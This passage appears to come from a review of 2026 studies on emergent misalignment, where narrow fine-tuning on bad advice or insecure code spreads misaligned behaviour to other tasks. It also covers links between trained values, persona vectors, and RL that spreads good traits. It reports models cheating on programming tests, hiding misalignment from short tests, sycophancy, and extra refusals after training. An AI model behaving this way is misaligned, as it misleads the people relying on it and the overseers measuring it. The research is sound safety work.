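*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment that varied pretraining itself. Models were pretrained on artificial tasks, with different amounts of a "misaligned" version of those tasks mixed in, then briefly fine-tuned on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. The pretraining mixture made little difference to how broadly the misaligned version spread when the task was easy. For a hard task, the spread relative to the change on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37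 as pretraining included more of the misaligned version. Pretraining may therefore matter most when a few fine-tuning steps can't teach the behaviour from scratch.

### Is there one "evil" feature?

A popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and narrow fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. Domingues and colleagues note that others think the effects spread beyond the fine-tuning task because of the intent implied by the data or because of the training process, and that the cause remains disputed.

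Li and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a single malicious character explains misalignment across fine-tuned models. For each model, they extracted the direction in its activations that separated misaligned answers from others. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04).

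They then removed the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice, which lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%. Different harmful datasets can evidently change different features, even when the resulting answers look similar.

### Format, length and the test itself

Other studies show that the measured spread depends heavily on details of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, which reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. The original test uses open questions in ordinary language, which resemble requests for advice more than coding tasks.

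Differences in answer length can make a model seem to recover from misalignment faster than it does. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after 40 safe examples and did not return in the third stage. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the third stage could make the model misaligned again. They tested only this model.

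Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the harmful data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the short prompts in the standard test. Longer test prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in both sizes of Qwen-2.5 that the study examined.

A short test can also miss the spread altogether. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original research, but scored 0.18 for discrimination on the larger test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions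 when the prompt began with instructions about coding.

Emergent misalignment still appears to be real, since the copies with good answers hardly changed. But these findings show that a single rate is a poor measure of how strongly a model links one kind of bad behaviour to another.

### Sixty-six values, one at a time

Developers mostly train for values they want, and these may be linked too. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the links among 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They chose values that were concrete, could show up in a single exchange and had a clear opposite. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding and discouraging users from relying on the model too much.

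The researchers used four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families, with about 7 to 32 billion weights. In one method, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of the 66 values, using 5,000 example answers per value. In the other, they first gave the models general instruction training, after removing examples related to any of the values. They then trained a separate copy for each value on 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Public data contained enough suitable pairs for 49 of the values. Together, the two methods produced 460 fine-tuned models.

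The test used 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions. In one, a gardener who has read conflicting advice about pruning roses demands a clear yes or no, so it is hard to be both direct and cautious about local conditions. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1 on how well it followed a given value.

Suppose *a* is a model's average score on value B before it trains on value A, and *a′* is its score on B afterwards. The generalisation score for the pair is

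*G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)* if the score on B rises

*G = (a′ − a) / a* if it falls

In an invented example, a model trains on honest feedback, and its score for avoiding padding rises from 0.60 to 0.70. It has closed a quarter of the remaining gap, so *G* is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45 instead, *G* is −0.15/0.60 = −0.25. Liu and colleagues call the table of *G* for every combination the generalisation matrix. It has a row for each trained value and a column for each tested one.

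Training a model on a value raised its score on that value, with an average *G* between 0.26 and 0.42 depending on the model and method. Scores on other values also changed. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen trained on pairs of answers, the average *G* was 0.33 for the trained value, while the average size of the change in other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18. The largest fall was −0.79. Some of these changes may come from preference training in general. The researchers did not test this by training a comparison model on pairs unrelated to the values.

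The pattern was much the same in all four models. The matrices had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between models trained with the same method, but 0.58 to 0.69 between the two methods, even for the same base model. The models may agree because they learned similar links from similar pretraining text, but much of the agreement could also come from the fine-tuning data and test scenarios they shared within each method.

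### Predicting the spread before training

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix without training on the values. In the simplest method, they used a separate text model to compare written descriptions of the values. Another method used the base model's activations. The researchers instructed the model to answer prompts in ways that supported a value and in ways that opposed it, then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. This difference gave a direction for that value, called a persona vector.

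The predicted link between two values is the cosine of the angle between their directions. If the directions for honest feedback and avoiding padding were 60 degrees apart, the cosine would be 0.5, so moving the activations one unit along the first would also move them half a unit along the second. Training on honest feedback should also reduce padding.

The best activation-based measures had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the observed spread, compared with 0.05 for the text descriptions. How similar two values sound in words is therefore a poor guide to whether training one will change the other. The persona vectors came from base models before value training, which suggests that pretraining had already organised the values in a way that affects later learning.

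Liu and colleagues also gave example answers, instead of descriptions, to the separate text model. Its predictions improved substantially, although the activation-based measures still did better. So part of what links two values is visible in the answers that express them.

A correlation of 0.45 means that the measure accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The measure cannot predict perfectly because a cosine is the same in both directions, whereas training on value A may change B more than training on B changes A. Liu and colleagues estimated that this limits any symmetric measure to a correlation of 0.89, which is still far above 0.45. Computing persona vectors from the actual training pairs improved the predictions slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

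The fine-tuning data may partly explain why training one value changes others. In a pair of answers that teaches honest feedback, the better answer may also have less padding, so the model would learn both values directly. The researchers assigned each pair to a value to which it was highly relevant, but they did not require it to be neutral on the others. Measuring how much of the change in other values comes from the model would require pairs that differ in only one value.

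The links may also affect how firmly a model holds several values together. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight Qwen on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its trained values. Models were more likely to return when the persona vectors of their six values were similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' text descriptions had no significant relation to whether models returned.

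### Good traits that spread

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same kind of spread could help developers. The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated difficult conversations about each trait in 12 domains. One conversation testing caution might be about withdrawing safely from a medication, and another about installing a risky software update.

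During reinforcement learning, these conversations replaced 5% of a model's usual training data, and the model received rewards for showing the relevant trait. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same computing power, but trained only on the usual data. Two other versions changed the domains, and a third kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness.

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Tests | Result against the baseline |
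|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | Good traits | 53 tests of alignment, safety and health | Better on 44; average gain 9.1 points |
| No health or science | Good traits | 10 tests of health and mental health | Gains across the tests |
| Health only | Good traits | 19 tests outside health | Better on 17; average gain 11.3 points |
| All domains | General helpfulness | 10 varied tests | No significant gains |

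The health-only model gives the clearest evidence that training one value can change behavior in other areas. Its added data contained no programming, yet on programming problems that a model can pass only by cheating, it scored 40.0% for avoiding cheating, compared with 13.6% for the baseline. The last row shows that the rewards mattered, since the same conversations had no measurable effect when training rewarded general helpfulness.

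The main model also resisted harmful prompting and fine-tuning better than the models it was compared with. A prompt telling it to give poor medical guidance lowered its average score on five health tests from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline fell from 0.395 to 0.144. Both responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful guidance. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned the main model on bad medical advice, its scores on three tests outside medicine fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning. That second comparison cannot separate the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general.

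The model trained on good traits improved significantly on 30 of the 53 tests and declined significantly on three. It also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals do not explain all the gains, because it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when neither model refused. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real users' conversations, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

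It's also unclear how far the traits had to generalise. A test of cheating at programming looks nothing like a health conversation, but both may reward admitting what one can't do. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and think shared tendencies like this probably explain the gains. Across a range of OpenAI models, however, the correlation between scores on different alignment tests averaged only 0.11, so good behaviour doesn't seem to be a single trait. Because every version started from a pretrained model, the experiment can't show whether pretraining or reinforcement learning created the links.

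### When the links help

Shared features help when a developer wants linked behaviours to change in the same direction. Honesty in health conversations is also useful in programming, so 5% of the data can improve behaviour in many situations that nobody wrote examples for.

The same links cause problems when a developer wants to change only one behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate. A developer who wanted only the warmth would also have to train against the sycophancy. That would take examples that separate the two traits, like the separating examples for grammar tasks. Kind answers that tell users they are wrong would be one kind.

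Adjusting the training process may not be enough to change one value without changing others. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. None taught the advice equally well while clearly limiting the broader misalignment.

Changing the data has worked better. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* identifies a region of a model's activations that predicts whether a set of harmless examples will prevent emergent misalignment. Rewriting harmless examples to fall within this region substantially reduced the misalignment in models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Whether examples keep a narrow lesson from spreading thus seems to depend on how the model represents them, so a developer may not be able to tell from their wording which ones will work.
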